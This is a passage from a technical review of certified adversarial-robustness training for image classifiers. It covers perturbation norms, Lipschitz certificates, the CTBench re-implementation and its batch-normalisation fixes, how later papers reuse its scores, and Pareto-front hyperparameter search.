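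The attack and the verifier should also agree on whether perturbed inputs must stay within the valid range. If only the verifier enforces this limit, the attack can succeed on an image that the verifier has correctly certified, and adversarial accuracy can fall below certified accuracy. If only the attack enforces it, adversarial accuracy stays at or above certified accuracy, but the gap between them widens.

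If inputs are standardised, the limits of the valid pixel range need to be standardised too. With a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of $s = 0.225$, black becomes −2 and white becomes about 2.44. Clipping these inputs to $[0, 1]$ would set every pixel darker than the mean to 0.

### Normalisation in Lipschitz-bounded networks

Some networks come with a certificate built into their design, usually for the Euclidean norm,

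$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j \delta_j^2}.$$

This norm limits the total size of a perturbation, whereas the $\ell_\infty$ norm, or maximum norm, limits each pixel value separately. The designs rest on the Lipschitz constant $L$, which bounds how far a function's output can move relative to its input: two inputs a distance $t$ apart give outputs at most $Lt$ apart. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on these networks, give the resulting certified radius for an image as

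$$\frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt{2}\,L},$$

where the margin is the gap between the highest and second-highest class scores. The $\sqrt{2}$ is there because the gap between two scores shrinks fastest when one falls and the other rises by the same amount. If the vector of scores moves a distance $t$, each of the two changes by $t/\sqrt{2}$, and the gap closes by $\sqrt{2}\,t$.

The Lipschitz constants of successive layers multiply to give a bound for the whole network, and designers usually hold every layer to a constant of at most 1. A layer that divides the input by $s$ has the constant $1/s$, or 4.44 for $s = 0.225$. If the rest of the network has constant 1, the radius in pixel units is therefore

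$$\frac{s \cdot \text{margin}}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

For an image with a margin of 0.5, leaving the normalisation layer out of the calculation gives a radius of 0.354 (about 90/255) instead of the correct 0.0795 (about 20/255).

Normalisation is not a disadvantage if the calculation includes it. Dividing by $s$ also moves the images further apart, so the network can reach margins up to 4.44 times as large, which offsets the smaller factor. Unequal deviations across channels do cause some loss, because the smallest $s$ sets the constant for the whole layer. With the deviations of 0.20, 0.225 and 0.25 used above, the constant is 5, although the third channel is stretched only fourfold. Dividing all channels by the same number avoids this loss, and subtracting the mean never changes the constant.

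Papers on these networks usually report certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at Euclidean radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 (0.141, 0.282 and 0.424). Researchers can evaluate one network at all three radii because the formula gives each image its own radius. They only need to count the correctly classified images whose radius is large enough. For a network with $L = 1$ on unstandardised inputs, the three radii require margins of about 0.20, 0.40 and 0.60.

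### Converting between the two norms

A CIFAR-10 image has 32×32 pixels in three colours, so a perturbation has $d = 3{,}072$ components. The sum of their squares is at least the largest square and at most $d$ times the largest square. Taking square roots gives

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \;\le\; \|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty, \qquad \sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4.$$

The left inequality is an equality when only one value changes, and the right one when every value changes by the same amount. A perturbation within 2/255 in the maximum norm can therefore have a Euclidean length of up to $55.4 \times 2/255 \approx 0.43$, and one within 8/255 can reach 1.74.

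A certificate in one norm carries over to another only if the ball in the second norm fits inside the certified ball, so the guaranteed radii are small.

| Certificate held | What it guarantees in the other norm |
|---|---|
| Maximum norm, 2/255 | Euclidean, 2/255 |
| Maximum norm, 8/255 | Euclidean, 8/255 |
| Euclidean, 36/255 | Maximum norm, 0.65/255 |
| Euclidean, 72/255 | Maximum norm, 1.30/255 |
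| Euclidean, 108/255 | Maximum norm, 1.95/255 |

A certificate at a usual radius in the Euclidean or maximum norm does not imply one at a usual radius in the other. Even at the largest usual Euclidean radius, a certificate covers a maximum-norm radius just short of 2/255, and a maximum-norm certificate at 8/255 falls far short of covering a Euclidean radius of 36/255. The two norms also allow quite different perturbations. A Euclidean radius of 36/255 lets an attacker change a single value by 36/255, which the maximum norm forbids at both usual radii. A random point in the maximum-norm ball of radius 2/255 typically lies about 64/255 from the original image in Euclidean distance, well outside the smallest usual Euclidean ball.

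The ranking of two classifiers can reverse with the norm, even when both are linear. Suppose that classifier A's margin depends on a single pixel value, with weight 1, and is 0.05 for a given image. The nearest misclassified point is 0.05 away in either norm, so A is robust at 2/255 (0.008) in the maximum norm but not at 36/255 (0.141) in the Euclidean norm. Classifier B's margin is a sum over all 3,072 values, each with weight $1/\sqrt{3072}$, and is 0.2 for the same image. Its Euclidean distance to the boundary is 0.2. In the maximum norm, an attacker can change every value by the full radius, so the distance is only $0.2/55.4 = 0.0036$, or 0.92/255. B is therefore robust at 36/255 in the Euclidean norm but not at 2/255 in the maximum norm. These distances are exact, so better verification wouldn't settle which classifier is more robust.

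Wong and colleagues tried to put the two norms on an equal footing by choosing Euclidean balls with roughly the same volume as the maximum-norm boxes. Their conversion, which they describe as an over-approximation within a constant factor, is

$$\epsilon_2 = \sqrt{d/\pi}\;\epsilon_\infty.$$

On MNIST, with 784 pixels, a maximum-norm radius of 0.1 gives 1.58, the value they use. On CIFAR-10 they convert 2/255 to 36/255, but the formula gives 62.5/255 for 3,072 components. It gives 36/255 only for the 1,024 pixel positions, which suggests that they left out the three colour channels. Correcting for the over-approximation as well gives an equal-volume radius of about 54/255. Because there are so many dimensions, the ball of radius 36/255 has less than $10^{-500}$ of the volume of the box it was meant to match. The other two usual radii are multiples of 36/255.

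Equal volume doesn't mean equal difficulty. Wong and colleagues' large MNIST network reached 96.33% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.1 in the maximum norm, while the same architecture trained for a Euclidean radius of 1.58 reached 44.53%. On CIFAR-10, their residual network scored 53.89% and 51.96% at the supposedly matching radii, so accuracy was similar across the two norms on one dataset but not the other. The Euclidean radius for MNIST is demanding because it is about half the smallest distance between any two digits in the dataset, which they put at about 3.24.

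Mao and colleagues restrict CTBench to the maximum norm, arguing that existing certified training algorithms focus solely on it. Wong and colleagues' experiments with the Euclidean norm are an exception, but the restriction does avoid any conversion between norms.

### What a paper must state

A radius is unambiguous if a reader can reconstruct the exact set of inputs that the verifier covered. The paper must therefore give the norm, the radius as an exact fraction or an unrounded decimal, and the range of pixel values it refers to. If the inputs are standardised, the paper must also give the mean and standard deviation of each channel and state whether the radius applies before or after standardisation. It must state whether the verifier and the attack clip to valid pixel values. It must report the training radius separately, particularly when researchers tune it as a multiple of the evaluation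 radius, as Kaulen and colleagues do.

A paper could adequately describe its perturbations as "maximum norm, radius 8/255 on pixel values from 0 to 1, applied before per-channel standardisation, with no clipping in the verifier and clipping to $[0,1]$ in the attack". Releasing the network with standardisation as its first layer is even safer, because other teams can then run their own verifiers on raw pixel values without converting the radius.

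## Re-running the methods in one codebase

Instead of quoting old scores, researchers can train every method again under the same conditions. Mao and colleagues did this in CTBench, a software library and benchmark presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. Because all the methods share one network, one training schedule per setting and one verification procedure, differences in the scores should come mostly from the methods and how well each was tuned.

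### The set-up

CTBench covers the six certified methods whose published scores appear above: IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR, TAPS, STAPS and MTL-IBP. It also includes ordinary PGD training and EDAC as baselines that train only against attacks. EDAC is a later variant of PGD training that takes an extra gradient step to make robustness carry over better to unseen images. All eight methods train the standard seven-layer network, but on TinyImageNet its last convolution uses a larger stride to save computation.

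Every method minimises a loss of the same form,

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{nat}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rob}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{nat}}$ is the ordinary loss on unperturbed images and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rob}}$ is the method's own loss. The last term combines an $L_1$ penalty on the weights with the regularisers that Shi and colleagues designed for the ramp-up. Mao and colleagues added the penalty to reduce overfitting, which was often strong in networks trained with published hyperparameters. They also averaged the weights over training for methods such as MTL-IBP, whose loss is not a good guide for choosing the best epoch.

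Within a setting, all methods train for the same number of epochs: 70 on MNIST, 160 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, and 240 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Most of this schedule comes from the MTL-IBP paper. Training time still differs between methods. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, training took about 12,000 seconds with IBP and about 110,000 with TAPS, because TAPS attacks each class separately.

To verify a network, Mao and colleagues first tried interval bounds, then CROWN-IBP bounds on the remaining images, and finally the branch-and-bound program MN-BaB, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. They tuned each method over the grid below, narrowing the search where they thought they could based on experience.

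| Hyperparameter | Methods | Values tried |
|---|---|---|
| $L_1$ weight | all | six values from $10^{-6}$ to $5\times10^{-5}$, plus $3\times10^{-6}$ at 2/255 |
| Weight $w$ on the robust loss | all | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1 |
| Training radius | all | twice the evaluation radius on MNIST at 0.1; 1, 1.25 or 1.5 times at 2/255; otherwise equal to it |
| Box size $\lambda$ | SABR, STAPS | mostly the published value, raised in steps of 0.1 if many images resisted attack but had no proof |
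| Gradient weight | TAPS, STAPS | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 |
| IBP weight $\alpha$ | MTL-IBP | 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 in the three small-radius settings; 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 in the other two |

The attacks inside the training losses use three restarts and between one and ten steps. MTL-IBP uses a single step at every perturbation size except 2/255, because more steps lowered its certified accuracy. Every experiment in the main comparison uses the same random seed. According to Mao and colleagues, the published results they compare against are the best of three seeds, which gives those results a small advantage.

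### Two faults in batch normalisation

While building the library, Mao and colleagues found two mistakes in how earlier code handled batch normalisation. During training, a batch-normalisation layer subtracts from each value $x$ the mean $\mu_B$ of its channel over the current batch of images, and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma_B$:

$$\frac{x-\mu_B}{\sigma_B}.$$

The layer also keeps running averages of both statistics for use after training. Once the statistics are fixed, the layer only shifts and scales its inputs, so intervals pass through it as through any linear layer. The best practice in certified training was to compute the statistics on the unperturbed images and use them for the interval bounds too.

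One mistake in the earlier code concerns gradient accumulation. If a batch doesn't fit into a graphics card's memory, the program can split it, process the parts one after another and add up their gradients before updating the weights. This should ideally give the same update as the whole batch, but the earlier code normalised each part with that part's own statistics. If a batch of 128 images were split into four, each part's means and deviations would be estimated from only 32 images, so the result would depend on the card's memory. CTBench runs the whole batch through the network once to compute the statistics and then uses them for every part. The extra pass takes little compute compared with a full update in certified training.

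The other mistake occurs within a single update. The earlier code typically used the running averages for the attack and the robust loss, but the current batch's statistics for the natural loss, so the two loss terms were computed on slightly different networks. Suppose a channel has a running mean of 0.5 and a running deviation of 1, while the current batch has a mean of 0.7 and a deviation of 2. A value of 0.6 is normalized to 0.1 with the running averages and to $-0.05$ with the batch statistics. After the ReLU, the neuron is active in the robust loss and inactive in the natural loss. CTBench uses the batch statistics for everything, including the attack, and sets them once per update.

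This second repair makes it possible to mix the natural loss into training. Gowal and colleagues had used such a mixture in 2018, but Mao and colleagues say the inconsistent statistics had forced later work to fix $w$ at 1. They were surprised to find that, at small radii, values below 1 can raise both natural and certified accuracy by a large margin. For example, the tuned value is 0.7 for SABR, TAPS, STAPS and MTL-IBP on MNIST at radius 0.1. But for IBP and CROWN-IBP, the two oldest methods, the best value was 1 in every setting, so mixing in the natural loss did not help them.

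### The scores beside the published ones

Each cell below gives the published certified accuracy and then CTBench's, in percent.

| Method | MNIST 0.1 | MNIST 0.3 | CIFAR-10 2/255 | CIFAR-10 8/255 | TinyImageNet 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 97.95 → 98.26 | 93.10 → 93.80 | 52.85 → 55.99 | 34.97 → 35.28 | 17.87 → 19.82 |
| CROWN-IBP | 97.76 → 98.21 | 92.98 → 93.90 | 53.97 → 57.11 | 33.38 → 32.59 | 17.93 → 22.14 |
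| SABR | 98.22 → 98.40 | 93.40 → 93.68 | 62.84 → 63.61 | 35.13 → 35.34 | 20.46 → 20.96 |
| TAPS | 98.39 → 98.52 | 93.62 → 93.95 | 61.56 → 61.27 | 35.10 → 35.25 | 20.82 → 21.58 |
| STAPS | 98.37 → 98.47 | 93.51 → 93.64 | 62.98 → 64.21 | 34.65 → 35.11 | 22.16 → 22.31 |
| MTL-IBP | 98.38 → 98.37 | 93.62 → 93.90 | 63.24 → 64.41 | 35.44 → 35.41 | 26.09 → 27.73 |

Certified accuracy rose in 26 of the 30 cases. The older methods gained the most. Averaged over the five settings, IBP gained 1.28 points and CROWN-IBP 1.59, while the four newer methods gained between 0.22 and 0.61. One would expect this pattern if researchers had been comparing new methods with weak baselines.

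Two of the four declines, both for MTL-IBP, were only 0.01 and 0.03 points. TAPS lost 0.29 points at 2/255, and CROWN-IBP lost 0.79 at 8/255. Shorter training may explain the CROWN-IBP decline, since CTBench trained its networks for 240 epochs and the best published ones had trained for up to 2,000, but Mao and colleagues did not test this.

The natural accuracies are more mixed:

| Method | MNIST 0.1 | MNIST 0.3 | CIFAR-10 2/255 | CIFAR-10 8/255 | TinyImageNet 1/255 |
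|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 98.84 → 98.87 | 97.67 → 98.54 | 66.84 → 67.49 | 48.94 → 48.51 | 25.92 → 26.77 |
| CROWN-IBP | 98.83 → 98.94 | 98.18 → 98.48 | 71.52 → 67.60 | 46.29 → 48.25 | 25.62 → 28.44 |
| SABR | 99.23 → 99.08 | 98.75 → 98.66 | 79.24 → 77.86 | 52.38 → 52.71 | 28.85 → 30.58 |
| TAPS | 99.19 → 99.16 | 97.94 → 98.56 | 75.09 → 74.44 | 49.76 → 49.96 | 28.34 → 28.64 |
| STAPS | 99.15 → 99.11 | 98.53 → 98.74 | 79.76 → 77.05 | 52.82 → 51.49 | 28.98 → 30.63 |
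| MTL-IBP | 99.25 → 99.18 | 98.80 → 98.74 | 80.11 → 78.82 | 53.35 → 54.28 | 37.56 → 35.97 |

Mao and colleagues write that natural accuracy also increased in most cases, but the majority is slim (16 of 30). Both accuracies rose in 14 cases. In another 12, certified accuracy rose while natural accuracy fell, so at least part of the gain may come from trading natural accuracy for certified accuracy. At 2/255 this happened to four of the six methods. MTL-IBP gained 1.17 points of certified accuracy and lost 1.29 of natural accuracy, and CROWN-IBP gained 3.14 and lost 3.92. Part of CROWN-IBP's certified gain also comes from the verifier. Its published score came from a fast bound, and on CTBench's own network MN-BaB certifies 2.25 points more than that kind of bound.

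### How much of the lead over IBP survives

Mao and colleagues illustrate the effect on the ranking with MNIST at 0.3. In the published figures, IBP leaves 6.90% of test images uncertified and the best methods leave 6.38%. IBP's excess error is therefore

$$\frac{100-93.10}{100-93.62}-1 = \frac{6.90}{6.38}-1 = 8.15\%.$$

In CTBench, IBP leaves 6.20% and the best method, TAPS, leaves 6.05%, so the excess is

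$$\frac{100-93.80}{100-93.95}-1 = \frac{6.20}{6.05}-1 = 2.48\%.$$

They call this quantity a relative reduction in certified error, but strictly it is IBP's excess error relative to the best method's error. The reduction relative to IBP's error would be 7.5% and 2.4%. The best method's lead over IBP shrinks from 52 test images to 15.

The same calculation gives quite different results in other settings.

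| Setting | Best method's lead over IBP, published (points) | Lead in CTBench (points) | IBP's excess error, published | Excess error in CTBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 27.3% | 17.6% |
| MNIST 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 8.15% | 2.48% |
| CIFAR-10 2/255 | 10.39 | 8.42 | 28.3% | 23.7% |
| CIFAR-10 8/255 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.73% | 0.20% |
| TinyImageNet 1/255 | 8.22 | 7.91 | 11.1% | 10.9% |

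In the two large-radius settings (MNIST at 0.3 and CIFAR-10 at 8/255), the newer methods lose about 70% of their lead. Their remaining lead at 8/255 is 13 images, less than the variation between seeds in CTBench's repeated runs. They keep about four fifths of their lead on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and nearly all of it on TinyImageNet. The abstract's statement that the advantage of recent algorithms "drops significantly" is therefore fair for large radii but too broad for small ones.

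The order among the methods changes too. On MNIST at 0.3, plain IBP now beats both SABR and STAPS, and CROWN-IBP ties with MTL-IBP. On TinyImageNet, CROWN-IBP had been 2.53 points behind SABR and is now 1.18 ahead.

### Code or tuning

CTBench changed the code and the hyperparameters together, so either could have caused the gains. Mao and colleagues separated their effects in one case, IBP on MNIST at 0.3.

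| Configuration | Certified (%) |
|---|---|
| Published result | 93.10 |
| Same hyperparameters, CTBench code | 93.18 |
| Tuned hyperparameters, CTBench code | 93.80 |

Here the new code accounts for 0.08 points of the gain and the tuning for 0.62, or almost nine tenths. The 0.08 is uncertain because it compares the best of three seeds with a single run. If the best-of-three figure is inflated, the new code helped by more than 0.08, but tuning was still clearly the larger factor.

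Mao and colleagues warn against reading the split this way and say that any full decomposition is "doomed to fail". One reason is that the repairs allow new hyperparameter values, such as $w = 0.7$, that nobody can test in the old code. The other is that published numbers are the best of several seeds, so even the original code with the original hyperparameters hardly reproduces them.

The first reason is sound for the newer methods at small radii, but it doesn't apply to IBP and CROWN-IBP, whose best $w$ is 1 throughout. The second is a practical obstacle, and running both versions of the code with several seeds each and comparing the averages would overcome it, though this would take more computation.

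CTBench includes one test across codebases, on a smaller five-layer network. It trains IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP in its own code and in the older code of De Palma and colleagues. Certified accuracy was 92.88% in CTBench's code and 81.81% in the older code for IBP, 92.62% and 90.87% for SABR, and 92.49% and 91.45% for MTL-IBP. IBP ranks first in CTBench's code but last, by a wide margin, in the older code.

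It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the code. According to the text, both codebases used the hyperparameters tuned for the seven-layer network, but the table's rows are labeled "Code and hyperparameters", which suggests that the hyperparameters differed as well. An 11-point gain from code alone would also be hard to reconcile with the 0.08 points measured on the larger network. The IBP network from the older code has only 93.16% natural accuracy, five points below CTBench's, so that run may have gone badly.

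A further experiment varied only the $L_1$ penalty for IBP. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, certified accuracy was 55.45% without the penalty and 55.99% with the best value. The published figure is 52.85%, so most of the gain over it comes from something other than the penalty.

Given this evidence, Mao and colleagues claim too much in the paper's main text when they say the results prove the importance of setting batch-normalisation statistics properly. They also claim too much on the conference poster, where they describe the gains as comparable to algorithmic advances "with only implementation changes". Their lay summary on the conference website is closer to the evidence. In it, they say that many older techniques perform much better than previously reported once each is carefully tuned under the same conditions.

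To check that the gains in their own study did not come from their code, Kaulen and colleagues took the best published configurations of four methods (IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP) and trained them unchanged on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 in their library, CTRAIN. This design is cleaner because only the code changes. They verified all four networks with fast CROWN bounds and reported adversarial accuracy as an upper limit on certified accuracy. The SABR result has no published score to compare with, because the SABR paper contains no scores from a fast verifier.

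### How later papers use the benchmark

A researcher with a new method can now quote CTBench's scores, train the new method in its code, or re-run the baselines in other code. De Palma (2026) quoted some scores and re-ran some baselines in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*. The paper is about distillation, in which a student network learns partly by imitating a teacher network. The teacher has the same architecture as the student but is trained only against attacks, so it is accurate but hard to certify. An extra loss term pulls the student's values just before the last layer towards the teacher's. The main version, CC-Dist, adds this term to CC-IBP, a close relative of MTL-IBP that averages margins instead of losses.

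For the main experiments, De Palma re-ran the baselines in the same code, six times for CC-IBP and four times for SABR, MTL-IBP and the older IBP-R. These runs switched off the distillation term to isolate its effect. Adding the term raises average certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and from 26.45% to 27.61% on TinyImageNet, but hardly changes it at 8/255.

An appendix compares CC-Dist with the best published result for each earlier method, several of which come from CTBench. The strongest competitor at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet is CTBench's MTL-IBP, with certified accuracies of 64.41% and 27.73%. CC-Dist scores 64.60% and 27.88% in its first run, but its averages, 64.43% and 27.61%, are about level with MTL-IBP's scores, which also come from single runs. CC-Dist has a clearer advantage in natural accuracy, leading by 2.73 points at 2/255 and 7.81 points on TinyImageNet.

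The same table appears to contain a copying error. For CROWN-IBP at 2/255, it pairs the natural accuracy that CTBench measured (67.60%) with the older certified accuracy that CTBench lists for comparison (53.97%). CTBench itself measured a certified accuracy of 57.11%. The error doesn't affect the top of the ranking, but it understates CROWN-IBP's certified accuracy by more than three points.

De Palma's re-runs also show that CTBench's SABR baseline on TinyImageNet is weak. CTBench reports 30.58% natural and 20.96% certified accuracy for SABR, 6.77 certified points behind MTL-IBP. De Palma's four SABR runs average 41.13% and 26.46%, level with MTL-IBP in the same code (41.20% and 26.37%). The main difference is probably the size of SABR's small box, which De Palma set with $\lambda = 0.004$ and CTBench with 0.4. CTBench's tuning rule could not have found the smaller value, because it started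 from the published one and only increased it. De Palma and colleagues had already published 25.85% for SABR in this setting, but CTBench's comparison column uses the lower score from the original SABR paper. So MTL-IBP's large lead over SABR on TinyImageNet, both in the published scores and in CTBench, seems to come from tuning.

SABR improved by 5.5 points even though these runs did not fully apply CTBench's batch-normalisation repair. De Palma's code attacks the network using the running averages, then computes the losses using statistics from the attacked images, so the attack targets a slightly different network from the one being trained. The code has no natural loss after the first epoch, so the conflict between natural and robust terms does not arise.

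The PGD baseline also appears weak. Mao and colleagues observe that at 8/255 certified training achieves better adversarial accuracy than PGD training (36.11% for SABR against 35.93%). De Palma's teacher, also a seven-layer network trained with PGD, reaches 41.62% at almost the same natural accuracy (78.16% against 78.71%). Both PGD networks were evaluated with AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks. The finding therefore holds only against CTBench's PGD network. CTBench's EDAC network, at 42.48%, is also well ahead of SABR.

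*Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) treats the benchmark as a method. Its comparison table for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 has a "CTBench" row alongside rows for IBP and MTL-IBP, all on a different network from CTBench's own. The row shows 58.30% certified accuracy, against 57.00% for MTL-IBP, but CTBench is a library of eight training methods and has no single score. The two rows' training times are almost identical (184.47 and 183.45 minutes), so the "CTBench" row may well be MTL-IBP trained with CTBench's code and settings. In that case, the 1.3-point difference is between two implementations of the same method.

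Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, built their method, AD-CERT, directly on the CTBench library. It also learns from an adversarially trained teacher, but it compares class probabilities instead of inner values:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_t(x)\,\|\,P_s(x_{\text{adv}})\big) + \alpha\,\ell(\underline{m}_{\text{IBP}}(x,\epsilon)).$$

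The first term measures how far the student's probabilities on the attacked image, $P_s(x_{\text{adv}})$, are from the teacher's on the clean image, $P_t(x)$. The second is the usual IBP loss.

The main table in the AD-CERT paper quotes CTBench's scores for most of the older methods. This is more defensible than quoting from scattered papers, because CTBench's scores share the same code, network and data. But the paper verifies its own networks with a different program, $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN. AD-CERT leads the best quoted ReLU network by 0.48 points at 2/255, 0.32 at 8/255 and 0.31 on TinyImageNet. On MNIST it leads by 0.01 and 0.03 points, or one image and three images. Mao and colleagues have released their trained networks, so anyone can run the new verifier on the baselines without retraining them.

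Melis and colleagues did re-run the competing distillation method, CC-Dist. They trained it in CTBench with the same teacher and verifier as AD-CERT, and with the hyperparameters they had chosen for AD-CERT.

| Setting | CC-Dist, published by De Palma (%) | CC-Dist, re-run in CTBench (%) | AD-CERT in the same test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 2/255 | 64.60 | 59.80 | 65.20 |
| CIFAR-10 8/255 | 35.52 | 34.55 | 35.60 |
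| TinyImageNet 1/255 | 27.88 | 23.57 | 27.68 |

The improvement of up to 5.40 points claimed in the abstract depends on the re-run at 2/255. AD-CERT leads the published CC-Dist score by 0.60 points, and would be slightly behind it on TinyImageNet. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning of CC-Dist and its teacher could narrow the gap. They note that the IBP weight and the $L_1$ penalty match De Palma's, and name the teacher as the main remaining difference.

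The teacher could matter a good deal, because De Palma trained several and kept the one that produced the best student. Batch normalisation may also matter, since De Palma takes the statistics from attacked images, while CTBench usually takes them from clean ones. At 2/255, the re-run network has almost the same natural accuracy as the published one (81.04% against 81.55%) and resists attacks nearly as well (69.97% against 70.71%), so the loss is mainly in certified accuracy. The published score is therefore the better estimate of what CC-Dist can do, even though the re-run shares its code, teacher and verifier with the method it is compared against.

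## Automated tuning and comparison by Pareto fronts

CTBench still represents each method by a single network. Kaulen and colleagues (ICML 2026) argue that methods cannot be ranked by comparing one network from each, however carefully researchers tune it. Natural and certified accuracy trade off against each other, so each method offers a range of networks instead of a single best one. Kaulen and colleagues used an automated search to find this range for IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP, and compared the ranges.

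### Why one network per method is not enough

In CTBench, Mao and colleagues instead aim to maximise certified accuracy, "like in prior work", and count any gain in natural accuracy as a bonus. Not all prior work had this aim, since De Palma and colleagues had tuned for the sum of the two accuracies.

CTBench tunes each method to maximise certified accuracy, which selects one end of the method's Pareto front. In a side experiment on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Mao and colleagues gradually weakened the regularisation of SABR, STAPS and MTL-IBP. As with TAPS on MNIST, natural and certified accuracy both rose up to an optimum, after which certified accuracy fell steeply. Networks from before the optimum are worse on both measures than the network at the optimum. Networks from after it might suit some users, but CTBench's rule never selects them.

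The rule ignores natural accuracy, though it gives a clear order of methods and certificates are the reason for using certified training. Kaulen and colleagues found one MTL-IBP network at 2/255 with 79.87% natural and 64.54% certified accuracy, and another with 79.10% and 64.61%. The second ranks higher under the rule because it certifies seven more test images, although it misclassifies 77 more.

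### Dominance and hypervolume

One network dominates another if it is at least as good on both accuracies and better on at least one. Suppose that three networks have these results:

| Network | Natural (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 |
| B | 75 | 64 |
| C | 74 | 62 |

B dominates C. Neither A nor B dominates the other, so together they form the Pareto front.

Hypervolume turns a front into one number. With two accuracies, it is the area of the set of accuracy pairs that some network on the front matches or beats, measured from a reference point. With the reference at zero for both accuracies, A covers $0.80 \times 0.60 = 0.48$. Most of B's rectangle overlaps with A's, so B adds only the strip above 60% certified accuracy, which is $0.75 \times 0.04 = 0.03$. C adds nothing, so the hypervolume is 0.51. A new network D with 78% natural and 63% certified accuracy would add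 a square of area $0.03 \times 0.03 = 0.0009$.

D is a useful compromise between A and B, but it raises the total hypervolume by less than 0.2%. If the reference point were 60% natural and 40% certified accuracy, the total would be 0.046 and D would add 2%. Kaulen and colleagues measure hypervolume from zero, so differences of a percent or two between their fronts can matter.

### How the search works

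The search tunes all of a method's hyperparameters together. Ten are common to all four methods, and each method has two to four of its own.

| Hyperparameter | Methods | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | all | 0 to 5 epochs |
| Ramp-up | all | 10 epochs to 75% of training |
| Learning rate | all | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-1}$ |
| Size and timing of two learning-rate cuts | all | three separate ranges |
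| Optimiser | all | Adam, AdamW, RAdam |
| $L_1$ weight | all | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-4}$ |
| Weight of the ramp-up regularisers | all | 0 to 1 |
| Training radius | all | 1 to 2 times the evaluation radius |
| Natural-loss weight $\kappa$, start and end | IBP, CROWN-IBP | 0 to 1 |
| Final weight $\beta$ on the CROWN-IBP bound | CROWN-IBP | 0 to 1 |
| Box size $\lambda$ | SABR | 0.001 to 0.5 |
| IBP weight $\alpha$ | MTL-IBP | 0.001 to 0.5 |
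| Attack steps, step size and radius factor | SABR, MTL-IBP | 1 to 10, 0.1 to 2, 1 to 3 |

For SABR, these ranges leave out some values chosen in earlier work, although Kaulen and colleagues say they include them all. CTBench's best box size $\lambda$ was 0.7 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 0.8 on MNIST at 0.3. At 8/255, the SABR network with the highest certified accuracy in the new search has $\lambda = 0.5$, the largest value allowed, and its certified accuracy is 0.38 points lower than that of CTBench's network. A wider range might have closed that gap.

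A single trial takes between about 20 minutes and five hours, so trying every combination is impractical. Kaulen and colleagues use Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new configuration based on the results of earlier ones. The search starts with ten random configurations, then fits two Gaussian processes, one for natural accuracy and one for certified accuracy. These statistical models predict the accuracy of untried configurations and estimate the uncertainty of each prediction, which is lower near configurations already tried.

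The search then picks the configuration with the largest expected hypervolume improvement,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{HV}(M \cup \{m\}) - \mathrm{HV}(M)\big],$$

where $M$ is the current front and $m$ the unknown pair of accuracies that the configuration will reach. Suppose that the front consists of A and B, and that the models give a configuration even odds of turning out like C or like D. Its expected improvement is $0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 0.0009 = 0.00045$. Another configuration has a 10% chance of reaching 82% natural and 66% certified accuracy, and otherwise adds nothing. Success would raise the hypervolume from 0.51 to 0.541, so its expected improvement is about 0.003. The search would try this riskier configuration first.

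Some parts of the range are of no interest. For example, SABR and MTL-IBP produce networks with hardly any certificates when $\lambda$ or $\alpha$ is close to zero. Kaulen and colleagues therefore set minimums for natural and certified accuracy, and a configuration that misses either one counts as no improvement. The minimums are 60% natural and 40% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 40% and 25% at 8/255, and 20% and 15% on TinyImageNet.

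The search replaces the complete verifier with a sequence of fast incomplete ones (IBP, then CROWN-IBP, then CROWN for the images still undecided). Their ranking of the final networks agrees fairly well with that of complete verification. The search also applies the minimum certified accuracy to the results of these fast verifiers, so it can reject a network that would meet that minimum only under branch and bound.

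Kaulen and colleagues run three searches of 100 trials each with different random seeds, in case one gets stuck, and merge the results, so every method gets 300 trials per setting. If the merged front has more than five networks, they group those that lie within 0.05 percentage points of each other and keep one at random from each group. A complete verifier, $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN, then checks the remaining networks with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and the final front uses its results. The main experiments tune on the test images, as is usual in the field. A repeat with separate validation images gave lower fronts.

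The study uses *CTRAIN*, RWTH Aachen University's open-source library for certified training. Version 1.0.0 runs one such search in a single function call, which takes the number of trials, the two minimum accuracies and a seed, and returns every network on the front. The documentation's example tunes on validation images, a stricter practice than in the paper's main experiments. The library also implements TAPS, STAPS and CC-Dist, which the study did not compare. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) released the trained networks as *Pareto-front models for Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms*, so others can verify them again without retraining.

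### The fronts

The table shows the two ends of each front after complete verification, with CTBench's single network for comparison. Each cell gives natural accuracy, then certified accuracy, in percent.

| Setting | Method | Highest natural | Highest certified | CTBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 2/255 | IBP | 75.26 / 54.29 | 69.18 / 55.99 | 67.49 / 55.99 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 79.49 / 54.13 | 76.33 / 60.94 | 67.60 / 57.11 |
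| | SABR | 83.10 / 60.03 | 79.90 / 64.49 | 77.86 / 63.61 |
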